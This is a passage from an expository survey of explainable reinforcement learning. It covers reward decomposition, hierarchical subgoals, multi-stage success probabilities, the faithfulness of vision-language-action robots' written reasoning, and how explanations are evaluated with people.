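On the nine-cell floor, the natural types are the goal, the lava and the cost of moves. Suppose the top middle cell is slippery again, so that one in ten attempts to step from there to the goal ends in the lava. The robot should then go right from the start and take the lower route.

| Action at the start | Goal | Lava | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
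| Right | 0.729 | 0 | −0.271 | 0.458 |
| Up | 0.656 | −0.073 | −0.271 | 0.312 |
| Difference | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.146 |

The last row is a *reward difference explanation*. Unlike the totals alone, it shows that the two routes take the same number of moves, and that going right is better because it avoids the lava and so makes reaching the goal more likely.

With many reward types, the full list can be overwhelming. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and a disadvantage of 6, the first two advantages are enough.

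The separate values are useful as an explanation only if they describe the same future behaviour. In the update, all of them must assume the same next action a⁺, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α × [r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)].

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in tables. An older method calculates the value of each reward type as if the agent's next action were the best one for that type alone. In a grid with treasure, gold and cliffs, an agent trained with the older method stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The decomposed values showed that it did this because it expected to collect the gold as well as the treasure if it did not end the episode yet, although it never went to get the gold.

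The designers of LunarLander added small rewards to guide learning, for example for approaching the landing pad. The method's explanations showed that these rewards governed almost all of the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where the team had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the method to robots and gives a language model access to the results to help interpret them.

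### The same values with different subgoals

Decomposed values still describe the whole future, so their meaning depends on where the agent goes next. Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, use the current subgoal to make this clear. Their example is not an arm but a simulated robot in a 12-metre square. It moves in steps of 25 cm and has to visit one target on the left and one on the right, in either order, while keeping away from an obstacle. One part of the reward covers navigation:

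−10 − (distance to each target not yet visited).

The other part is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to the obstacle.

The team first trained an agent without layers and placed it exactly between the targets. It slightly preferred going east, and the obstacle values were very low. Based on these values, the robot could have been heading for the right-hand target, in which case the obstacle would not matter, or it could have been about to take one step away from the obstacle and then turn left. When the team edited the state so that the right-hand target counted as visited, the obstacle values became noticeably larger, although the robot was in the same place.

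In the layered version, a high-level policy picks one of 121 points on a grid, and the low-level policy has ten steps to get there. Both versions trained until they succeeded every time. The team then kept the layered robot in the same position and changed only the subgoal. With the obstacle between the robot and the subgoal, the best action was south, because it avoided larger penalties. With the subgoal in an unobstructed direction, the best action was east, because the gain in navigation outweighed a small disadvantage from the obstacle. The obstacle value for going east was ten times as large in the first case, even though the move ended in the same spot both times.

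This is stronger evidence that a subgoal affects the agent's actions than the Dot-to-Dot heatmap is, because only the subgoal was changed. The equivalent test for a robot arm would be to move the subgoal to the other side of the box and see whether the arm changes direction.

The rewards in this experiment also favour reachable subgoals. The high-level policy gets −10 when the robot misses a subgoal and −4 when the robot reaches one, with bonuses for visiting the targets. But ten steps cover only 2.5 metres, and the subgoal doesn't show what the robot will do after that. A robot heading for a point a metre to the south could still visit either target first, so the subgoal explains its next few moves but may leave the order of the targets unclear.

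Rietz and colleagues also point out weaknesses in any explanation based on Q-values. A small obstacle penalty can mean the robot will steer clear of the obstacle, or that it has not yet learned the obstacle is there. In their experiment, the obstacle values kept changing drastically long after the success rate had settled near 100%, so the explanation depended on when training stopped. Dot-to-Dot's heatmap could have the same problem, since it shows the values of a single trained policy.

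The team designed both the subgoals and the reward types by hand, which would be harder for an arm that has to grasp, turn and release objects. In this experiment they decomposed only the low-level rewards, so the explanation covers each move towards a subgoal but not the choice of that subgoal. Their framework would also allow them to decompose the high-level rewards. Like Beyret and colleagues, they did not test their explanations on people, and they describe a user study as the most important future work.

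## How can a task with several stages be explained as a whole?

A reason for an action can be good for one stage of a task but bad for the task as a whole. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug and hang it on a hook by its handle. It lifts the mug 95% of the time if it grips the handle and 90% of the time if it grips the rim. Once it has lifted the mug, it gets it onto the hook only 20% of the time with the handle grip, compared with 90% with the rim grip. We could truthfully explain that the robot chose the handle because that grip gives it the best chance of lifting the mug. But its chance of finishing the task is then only 19% (0.95 × 0.2), compared with 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if it grips the rim.

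### Success counts for a three-stage mission

In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) applied the success counts of Cruz and colleagues to a simulated spaceship on a ten-by-ten grid. The cells are numbered from 0 to 99, row by row from the top left. The ship has to escape from a corner with four black holes, collect a shield and fly home through a wormhole, which destroys the ship if it doesn't have the shield.

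| Stage | From cell | To cell | Training episodes | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape the black holes | 0 | 31 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Collect the shield | 31 | 93 | 15,000 | 100 |
| Reach the wormhole | 93 | 7 | 20,000 | 100 |

The team trained the agent on each stage from that stage's own starting cell and made a table of success counts for each stage. A template turns these counts into answers. If a user asks why the ship went down from cell 11 and not left, the answer can be that going down gives it a 60% chance of escaping the black holes, while going left gives it only 25%. For cell 16, during the last stage, the answer can be that going up gives the ship an 80% chance of reaching the wormhole, compared with 30% for going left.

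These figures understate the trained agent's chances of success because they include exploration during training. Nothing on this grid happens at random, so a ship that follows one of the best routes the agent found will complete all three stages in 25 moves every time. The team set the exploration rate to 0.7, which normally means that the agent picks a random move 70% of the time. Cell 21, directly below cell 11, has a black hole on either side, so an agent exploring at that rate would fly into one of them on 35% of its moves from there. Counting runs of the finished policy would remove this effect, but going left from cell 11 might then also score 100%, since the ship could turn back.

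### Why an average is not the chance of finishing

Each table covers only one stage, so Muñoz and colleagues averaged the three tables entry by entry to get figures for the whole mission. They called these averages global probabilities of success.

An average of stage probabilities is not the chance of completing every stage. Suppose the three stages succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each on condition that the stages before it have succeeded. Out of 1,000 missions, 600 get through the first stage, 420 of those get through the second, and 336 of those get through the third. The chance of finishing is therefore 33.6%, while the average is 70%. The correct calculation is

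P(mission) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2),

where the vertical bar means "given success in". The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, and the average can never be smaller than it. Averaging these conditional probabilities therefore overstates the chance of finishing, unless every stage is certain or every stage is impossible. If the first two stages always succeed and the last one never does, the average is still 67%.

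Another problem with the global table is that it averages figures for the same cell across different stages. For example, the move up from cell 17 into the wormhole always succeeds in the third stage, because the ship has the shield. In the second stage the ship has no shield, so under the task's rules the move always fails. In the first stage the ship never reaches cell 17, because the only way out of its corner is through cell 31, where the stage ends. If untried moves count as 0, the average is 33%, although the true chance is 100% with the shield and 0% without it.

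Muñoz and colleagues note that no entry in the global table reaches 100%, which they consider correct because no single move guarantees the ship's return. But each entry is an average of three figures and can reach 100% only if all three do, so the table would have no 100% entry anyway. And flying into the wormhole with the shield does guarantee the return.

For a move in the first stage, the figure the user needs is

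P(mission | s, a) = P₁(s, a) × P₂(31) × P₃(93).

P₁(s, a) comes from the first table, P₂(31) is the chance of getting from cell 31 to the shield, and P₃(93) is the chance of getting from there to the wormhole. If P₂(31) is 0.7 and P₃(93) is 0.8, going down from cell 11 gives the ship a 33.6% chance of completing the mission, and going left gives it 14%. Every successful first stage ends in the same cell, so P₂ and P₃ are the same for both moves, and down is still the better one.

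The mug is different because the robot can finish the first stage with either of two grips. The general formula adds up over all the ways e in which a stage can end successfully:

P(task | s, a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(remaining stages | e).

### What the state has to record

This formula works only if e includes everything about the first stage that matters later, such as the grip in the mug task and the shield in the spaceship task. But the spaceship's network receives only the ship's position, through 100 inputs, one for each cell. In cell 17, the ship should go up only if it has the shield, but the network's input is the same either way. Training the stages separately avoids this problem because the program always keeps track of which stage it is running.

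An agent that flies the whole mission needs a state that records both its cell and whether it has the shield, which doubles the number of states to 200. The original counting method, applied to complete missions, then gives the global figure without combining tables. But this approach needs more training, because very few missions succeed early on.

An agent with a high-level policy may still need memory. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Deep Goal Reasoning* (2020) describes a corridor in which an agent earns the full reward only if it visits a marked cell before going to the end. A two-level agent without memory can do this by choosing the end as its next goal whenever it is in the marked cell. If the task requires two visits, the agent fails because it cannot distinguish the first from the second. The spaceship's mission is like the one-visit task. A high-level policy could choose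 the wormhole whenever the ship is in the shield's cell, and the current subgoal would then indicate to the low-level policy that the ship has the shield.

### A guaranteed minimum

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, prove a lower bound on how often a task with several stages succeeds. They define each stage by the states where it may start, the states where it should end and a time limit. They build a small model of the whole task, in which each stage c either succeeds with probability p_c or ends the attempt. If every stage succeeds with at least its probability p_c *from every state where it may start*, the real system completes the task at least as often as the model predicts. When the stages run in a fixed order, this prediction is the product of their probabilities p_c.

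The condition on starting states makes the guarantee cautious. For the mug, the figure for hanging would have to be 20%, because the robot might arrive with its fingers around the handle. A designer could avoid this by making each grip the start of a separate stage. The guarantee also depends on test runs, since Neary and colleagues can only estimate how well each stage performs.

Their program also works backwards from a target. If a task with three stages in a row has to succeed 95% of the time, each stage needs to succeed 98.3% of the time. If training cannot get one stage above 97%, the other two need 99.0%. In the experiments, which included a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms, the system planned routes that avoided difficult stages and did not train stages it did not need. Neary and colleagues wanted to verify agents, not explain them, but the same figures could explain why a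 robot took a longer route, if its chance of crossing the next room was too low.

### Steps with names

Some agents can explain why a step is needed, such as why the ship needs a shield, because their high-level steps come from a *symbolic planner*. This program searches for a sequence of steps using written rules about what each step requires and changes. A user cannot get such reasons from a probability for the whole task.

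*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a planner for the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down to a key, go back up and open a door. This takes more than 200 joystick moves. The planner proposes a sequence of steps, and a neural network learns the joystick moves for each one. Another component scores the steps and heavily penalises any that succeeded in fewer than 90% of the last 100 attempts, so the planner stops using them. The agent learned ten of the 13 possible steps, and the final plan contains seven. It reached the maximum score of 400 after about 1.5 million samples of play, while a layered agent without a planner did not reach it reliably in 2.5 million.

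The steps have labels such as "middle platform to right door, with key". The same trip without the key is a separate step, so this agent's state records whether the player has the key. The spaceship's state leaves out this kind of information. The agent learned both versions of the trip, but the plan includes only the one with the key. The plan shows that the player is climbing down a ladder to get the key and needs the key for the door.

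The plan faithfully explains which network controls the player, because it determines that choice, but it does not explain the joystick moves within a step. People also have to supply the rules, six named locations and a program that recognises those locations in the image. Lyu and colleagues suggest, for example, that such a program could check whether the outlines of the player and the key overlap. If the program made a mistake, the plan would show "with key" when the player had no key.

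The rules also don't fully explain a plan, because the agent chooses between possible plans by the rewards it has learned to expect. In a second task, a taxi could deliver a passenger and also pick up a coupon worth 10 points. Lyu and colleagues lowered the reward for the delivery in steps, from 50 points to 5. Once it had fallen to 15, the agent switched to the best plan, which was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. A user could see from the new plan what the agent would do, but would need to know its expected rewards to understand why it abandoned the passenger.

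More recent work tries to reduce how much people have to write. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025), the agent knows which objects exist in a crafting game but not which objects require which others. It first learns to obtain some objects reliably, then obtains them deliberately and observes what becomes possible. Once it can get both wood and stone, it discovers that a pickaxe requires both. The method is meant to make training more efficient, but the resulting diagram of these requirements would also let an agent explain that it is collecting wood to make a pickaxe. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) argues for symbolic plans in teams of agents, where people can read the team's strategy from the plan but could hardly extract it from a single large network.

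### Skills that call other skills

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) name the subtasks but don't use a planner. Their agent moves coloured blocks in Minecraft. Each of its 24 tasks is a two-word instruction that combines a skill (find, get, put or stack) with one of six colours. The agent learns the skills in that order, and a new skill can use the earlier ones only by issuing these instructions. To stack blue blocks, for example, it can issue "get blue", and the policy for getting blocks can then issue "find blue". If a user asks why the agent is turning left, the instruction one level up shows that it is looking for a blue block, and the level above that shows what the block is for.

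The instructions are an input to the lower policy, like the subgoals in Dot-to-Dot. There is some evidence that the agent uses the colours in them correctly. Shu and colleagues trained it to pick up blocks in rooms with only one block, then tested it in rooms with several. It got the right block 94% of the time, compared with 29% for an agent without layers.

An instruction still does not guarantee the result. When the team removed a wall to make a bigger room, the success rate fell from 97% to 65% for getting a block and from 96% to 61% for stacking. In one published plan, the agent issues the same "find" instruction twice in a row because the first attempt did not complete it. People chose the skills' names and the order in which the agent learned them. Neither this team nor Lyu's tested whether users understood the plans.

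### Subgoals found after training

Many agents are not hierarchical, so they have no explicit subgoals to display. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) looks for subgoals in the behaviour of a trained policy.

The method starts with the probability that the policy moves the agent from one state to another in a single step. The probability of a longer path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as with the stages of a mission. Giving each step a length of −log(probability) turns this product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path between any two states.

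The method then groups states that have likely paths between them. Within each group Φ, it looks for the states that the agent passes through on its way out, using the count

C(s, Φ) = number of most likely paths from other states in Φ to states outside Φ that pass through s.

States with high counts become the subgoals, which the team calls *strategic states*. A penalty prevents the method from choosing several that are close together.

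In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. Where a room had two doors, the method ranked the door that led directly to the goal's room above the other. Larger tasks have too many states to analyse at once, so the team analyses only those within a few moves of the current state. With a limit of six moves in a task with a locked door, the strategic states showed the agent first facing the key and then picking it up. Each explanation therefore covers only the next part of the task, and a user has to put several together to follow the whole.

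Strategic states differ from the important states that HIGHLIGHTS selects, which the agent may not be trying to reach. Unlike the subgoals in Dot-to-Dot, a strategic state only summarises where the policy tends to go, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Strategic states also depend somewhat on the settings. In a small version of Pac-Man, raising the limit from three moves to six shifted Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by 1.14 cells on average.

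Luss and colleagues tested their strategic-state explanations on people with technical backgrounds. They trained one Pac-Man agent to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost, then asked participants which agent each explanation described, with "unclear" as an option. They compared their explanations with Viper-D, which shows the rules of a decision tree that imitates the agent, along with boards that mark the positions each rule covers. The team received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. The remaining participants identified the agent more accurately from strategic states than from Viper-D (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% for Viper-D.

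This is better evidence than a rating. But the two explanations also looked very different, and ordinary game boards may be easier to read than rules. The team chose the number of groups with human understanding in mind, which favours groups that look sensible. Participants only had to recognise the agent's general aim, which is easier than predicting where it will go next.

### How much detail to give

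An explanation of a long task can list every step or only the main ones. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, asked participants to imagine being trapped in an office building after an earthquake, with a robot to guide them out. The building had changed, so the robot took a different route from the one they expected and had to explain the changes.

Their method groups related changes under a common cause. For example, a power cut explains both why a door has locked and why the lift is out of order. The robot gives the cause first and adds details only if the person would still not understand its route. The researchers compared this with two methods that give every detail. One presents the details in an order meant to be easy to follow, and the other spreads them out over the journey. The researchers included some random actions so that participants had something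 to object to.

| | Causes first | All details, spread out | All details, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of items explained | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions questioned (correct answer: 3 of 36) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

The results come from 54 usable responses across ten scenarios. Participants who got every detail in order questioned more than twice as many actions as they should have, so the extra information seems to have made sensible actions look suspicious. Participants also reported the lowest mental effort when the robot gave causes first.

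Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama infer from how well people did that they prefer explanations organised in this way. They do not report asking people to choose between levels of detail, although Muñoz and colleagues cite the study as proof of such a preference. The better explanations were also less than half as long, so they may have worked because they were short rather than because they grouped the changes by cause. Comparing explanations of equal length would separate the two effects.

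A system could also let the user choose how much detail to get. The spaceship could begin by saying that it is fetching a shield because the wormhole would destroy it otherwise, and give its chances for each move only if someone asks. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) develops this kind of exchange for planning software, using a language model between the user and the planner's explanations. Its study of 131 people compared two explanation interfaces, one of which used the language model. Participants earned a bonus of up to £5 based on the quality of their best plan, so they had a reason to ask for the details they needed and ignore the rest.

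## Do recent robot models state their subgoals, and do they follow them?

People named the steps for the Minecraft and Montezuma's Revenge agents, but recent robot models can describe their next step in words or draw a picture of it themselves. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained to process text and images together, largely on internet data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, lists embodied reasoning and thinking among its main advances.

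Such a model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as to put a carrot on a plate, and outputs the robot's next movements. OpenVLA, an openly available model, describes each movement with seven numbers. It sorts each number into one of 256 ranges and treats the range as a word, so it predicts a movement the same way a language model predicts a sentence. Other models output a *chunk* of several movements at once.

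Most of these models learn largely by imitation. People steer a robot through many tasks, and training makes the model more likely to output the movements they chose. Imitation needs no rewards and produces no Q-values on which to base explanations.

Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, let their model attempt each task several times in simulation and score each attempt against the rest of its group:

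advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed and the reward for success is 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every word and movement in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces words that did not contribute to the success.

### A written next step

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that writes its next step before it moves. If someone tells it to put the dishes in the sink, it can write "pick up the plate" and then generate movements for that step. The same network is both the high-level and the low-level policy.

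The team labelled the steps in its recordings by hand. It had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. In three unfamiliar homes, the robot consistently succeeded at tasks such as putting dishes in the sink.

Let i be the instruction, o the images and joint positions, g the written step and a the movements. The model splits its decision into two parts:

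π(g, a | o, i) = π(g | o, i) × π(a | o, g).

The last term does not contain i, so the instruction can affect the movements only through the written step. That makes the step more likely to be faithful than a caption added afterwards. But the images still affect the movements directly, so if the training homes nearly always had a plate beside the sink, the robot could learn to grasp the plate regardless of the written step.

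*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) shows this kind of shortcut with instructions. During training, a visual cue always matched the instruction. When the two conflicted in a test, the standard model followed the cue.

### A chain of reasoning with object positions

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model based on OpenVLA to restate the task, list a plan, name the current step and give a direction such as "move left". The model then writes the image coordinates of the gripper and the objects in view. In one example, the robot had to put a sponge on a towel. The model planned to move to the sponge, pick it up, carry it to the towel and put it down. It added that the sponge was below the gripper, so the robot should move down.

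A program worked out the direction of each movement from the recording, image models located the objects, and the language model Gemini wrote a plan and reasons to fit. Nobody had recorded what the people steering the robot were thinking, so the training text is a rationalisation of their movements, like the reasons that Ehsan and colleagues generated for Frogger. Unlike the Frogger system, the robot writes its text before it moves and uses that text as an input.

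The team compared this model with one that wrote nothing and one that wrote only the plan and steps. All three used the same recordings, and each had 314 trials on a real robot arm.

| Camera view | No text | Plan and steps only | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 48% | 66% |
| New | 30% | 48% | 64% |

From the familiar view, most of the gain came from adding positions and directions. Generating the chain slows the model, because it has to produce about 350 word-like units per movement instead of seven. Keeping parts of the chain fixed for several movements recovers some of the lost time.

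The chain can also help people diagnose failures. When one robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its chain showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another. They found that the text and the movements often correlate strongly, but this would also happen if both were based on the same image and the text had no effect on the movements.

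### A picture of the next state

*CoT-VLA* (2025) uses an image as the subgoal. The model first generates an image of how the scene should look a little later, then a short sequence of movements to get there. It generates each piece of the image based on the earlier ones, but predicts the movements together.

For the carrot task, the picture might show the gripper closed around the carrot. This specifies details that "pick up the carrot" leaves open, such as where the gripper should hold it. An observer can also check the picture against the camera image a moment later. But the picture shows everything else on the table too, so the observer has to spot what is supposed to change.

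In a comparison by Yin and colleagues, CoT-VLA succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA, which doesn't predict a picture, succeeded in 76.5%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the picture alone.

Later models combine or replace these forms. *dVLA* (2025) generates both a picture and written reasoning. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) argues that words and pictures convey too little detail for precise movement, so its model first sketches a rough path. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) keeps the reasoning in the network's internal numbers, which are trained so that a separate, unchanged language model can turn them into text. The robot's movements depend on the numbers and not on that text, so the text needs the same kind of check as a probe's output.

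### Leaving the text out

Training a robot model on reasoning can improve it even if it generates no reasoning when it acts. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using the same reasoning data.

| Training | Text when acting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | none | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then movements | none | 72.8% | 69.4% |
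| Both together, with the reasoning sometimes missing | none | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Both together | full chain | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, a policy that acted without writing out its reasoning kept almost all of the gain. Chen and colleagues propose that learning to write about object positions, for example, gives the network internal features that also help with movement. Adding meaningless tokens instead of reasoning lowered success to about 64%, so the gain does not come from extra computation alone.

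A robot that succeeds more often after learning to reason is therefore not necessarily following its text. On the real robot, the text seemed to help. The policy that learned reasoning and acting together but wrote nothing scored 17 points lower than the policy that wrote the full chain, and it tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles. The policy that learned reasoning first scored eight points lower than the full-chain policy, but this gap could be due to chance because each had only about 111 trials. Some robots succeeded despite writing chains with mistakes, so their movements can't have depended on every part of the text.

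*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) removed one part of the chain at a time. Success fell most without the part that locates objects and least without the part that describes the motion, which suggests that the network can infer some of the motion without generating a description of it.

### Putting the wrong text in

A robot may be able to perform tasks without text and still follow text when it is provided. Yin and colleagues tested this on their model after it had learned from demonstrations but before reinforcement learning. The middle column covers ten tasks that share one scene, where the robot can tell what to do only from language.

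| Text given to the policy | Ten tasks in one scene | All of LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chain | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| None | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| A random chain | 60.2% | 85.1% |

Removing the chain lowered the score by almost nothing, but a random chain lowered it by 37 points in the shared scene, so the movements do respond to the text. The chain normally repeats the instruction, so each can hide the other's influence, as the two upper-route clusters did on the nine-cell floor.

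Yin and colleagues nevertheless describe reasoning learned from demonstrations alone as a passive narrative. Their main evidence is a test with changed limits on the robot's joints, in which success fell by 32.0 points for the model with this reasoning and by 31.6 for a model without reasoning. After reinforcement learning, success fell by 24.4 points with the reasoning chain and 27.7 without it, so the chain accounts for only 3.3 points of the 7.6-point improvement. Reasoning learned from demonstrations did not help the robot adapt in this test, but the random chains show that it was not passive.

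Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the text is true either, because the reward depended on success and the format of the chain, not on its content.

A random chain might also disrupt the robot just by being unusual. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change on the same model. They swapped only the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes of each combination on the ten tasks that share a scene.

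| Instruction | Chain | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, restoring the correct chain raised success in all ten tasks. The images and instruction stayed the same, so the difference must come from the chain. This shows that the text helps produce the movement, as it must to be a faithful explanation.

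The influence is only partial. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. Unlike π0.5, this model also feeds the instruction directly into its choice of movements:

π(r, a | o, i) = π(r | o, i) × π(a | o, i, r),

where r is the chain. With a correct instruction and a wrong chain, the robot still completed the original task in three out of four episodes. Anyone who had relied on the chain would have expected it to go for a different object.

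That figure probably understates how closely the robot follows its text, because most of the substituted objects were not in the scene for it to go to. The team watched five episodes with a wrong chain. Two failed, and in both the robot acted on the object that the chain named. The edited runs also passed text to the model in a slightly different way, and the team did not measure how much that alone affected success.

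In the other three groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene or a fixed goal gives the robot more of the information it needs, a wrong chain lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. The result also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment with another robot model, GraspVLA. When the instruction didn't match the chain, GraspVLA carried out the chain's task in 94% of trials and never carried out the instruction's task.

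This is limited evidence for a general answer. The most careful test covers one model and ten simulated tasks, and involves only text. An equivalent test for CoT-VLA would replace the predicted picture with one showing the carrot in a different place, then check where the robot puts the carrot.

### When the text is right and the movement is wrong

A robot model can state a correct plan and still make the wrong movement. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that their model's written plans were always right on a set of familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movements. In one example, the model planned to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

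Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the outcome does not match the plan. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by what caused the behaviour. By their definition, a robot that reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops it has still given a faithful explanation. If it reaches for the cream cheese instead, something other than the plan probably determined its target.

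To fix this, they generate ten possible movement sequences for each written step and simulate the results. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares each final image with the step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of them. It also gives the text more control over the robot, because changing the step would change which movements pass. However, the method needs an accurate simulation, and GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object. The Astribot Team's *Mind to Hand* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to make the movements more consistent with the reasoning.

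A model's actions can become more consistent with its written reasoning without the reasoning gaining any influence over them. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged the written reasoning in 200 samples. The planned path often moved closer to an expert's path even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so some of the improvement apparently did not depend on the reasoning.

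Foutter and colleagues' strict test of faithfulness is to overwrite the model's reasoning text. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right", the car should turn right. They consider this impractical as a training goal, so they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the action fit together, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. Their consistency score was 4% higher than with an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. They acknowledge that a policy could pass every check without basing its actions on its stated reasoning. They also altered images to create rare situations, such as an obstacle in the road. In these tests, their model was 1.6 times as responsive as an existing one, which is better evidence that its decisions depend on what it describes.

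Their strict definition, taken literally, makes the path depend only on the last written decision, so a car that had written "turn right" could no longer use its cameras to see where the bend was. A robot needs images as well as text to control its movements, so its text can explain which object or direction it chose but not every detail of its movement.

### Correcting a robot through its text

If a robot's written reasoning influences its movement, people should be able to correct the robot by editing that reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues tried this on their hardest tasks, where their robot succeeded 32% of the time without help. A person could interrupt each attempt once, for example to tell the robot that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning, and the robot used the new version for five steps. Success rose to 80%. Two models without written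 reasoning received similar help through their instructions and improved less.

The 48-point gain also came partly from the person, who knew what the robot had got wrong and chose when to step in. Interrupting at the same moments with irrelevant remarks would show how much of the gain came from the content of the corrections.

Black and colleagues used similar guidance to produce training data. Expert users watched the robot and gave it each next step in words, while the low-level policy carried out the movements. Training on these recordings then improved the model's own choice of steps.

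## Do these explanations help people understand and predict agents?

A person who corrects a robot by editing its text has to know what the robot is about to do wrong. People who approve agents for use, look for their faults or work beside them need similar knowledge. A faithful explanation may not give them that knowledge, so researchers also have to test explanations on people, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

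### Four things a study can measure

- *Satisfaction*: participants rate an explanation or choose the one they prefer.
- *Agreement*: participants judge whether the explanation gives the right reason, or pick the reason they would have given themselves.
- *Prediction*: participants say what the agent will do next, and researchers compare their answers with what it does.
- *Task success*: participants use the explanation for something with a right answer, such as choosing the better of two agents or noticing that an agent has the wrong goal.

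Cruz and colleagues measured satisfaction with success probabilities, the ten- and twenty-person attribution studies measured agreement, and the HIGHLIGHTS study measured task success.

Explanations can increase people's satisfaction and agreement without improving their predictions or task success. For example, the robot on the nine-cell floor goes up from the start only because its training data contain only the upper route, but it could come with the explanation "I go up to keep clear of the lava".

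| Measure | Question | Likely effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does this help you understand the robot? | Ratings rise, because the reason is short and sensible |
| Agreement | Is this why the robot goes up? | Most people say yes |
| Prediction | The lava is now in the top middle cell. Where does the robot go from the start? | More people answer "right", which is wrong |
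| Task success | Which of two robots would you send across a floor where the lava moves? | None, if both robots give the same reason |

The robot's policy depends only on its current cell, so the robot still goes up and ends in the lava. On the original floor, people would have correctly predicted "up" despite the false explanation. A prediction test therefore needs situations where true and false explanations lead to different predictions.

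The explanations people prefer can also differ from the ones that help them judge an agent accurately. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared pairs of explanations and chose the one in each pair that best helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. But in a study by Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, people who got every detail of a robot's route judged its actions less accurately than people who got a short explanation.

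### Questions with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly. Ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the researchers word the questions. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. A misleading explanation can also change behaviour, so most of the measures they propose are based on correct answers or the results of working together.

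They illustrate the measures with a small simulated world where a soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

| What participants do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the soldier move north? | The answer may be easy to guess and explains little about long-term behaviour |
| Identify the goal | Is it protecting the villager or only hunting skeletons? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
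| Predict the next subgoal | Is it heading for the nearest bridge? | There is no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Find a change that would alter the action | Would it attack if the villager stood closer? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Work with the agent | Does the team score more when the soldier announces its plans? | A team can do well without explanations |

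Researchers can also time people's answers, which is easy, but the results are noisy.

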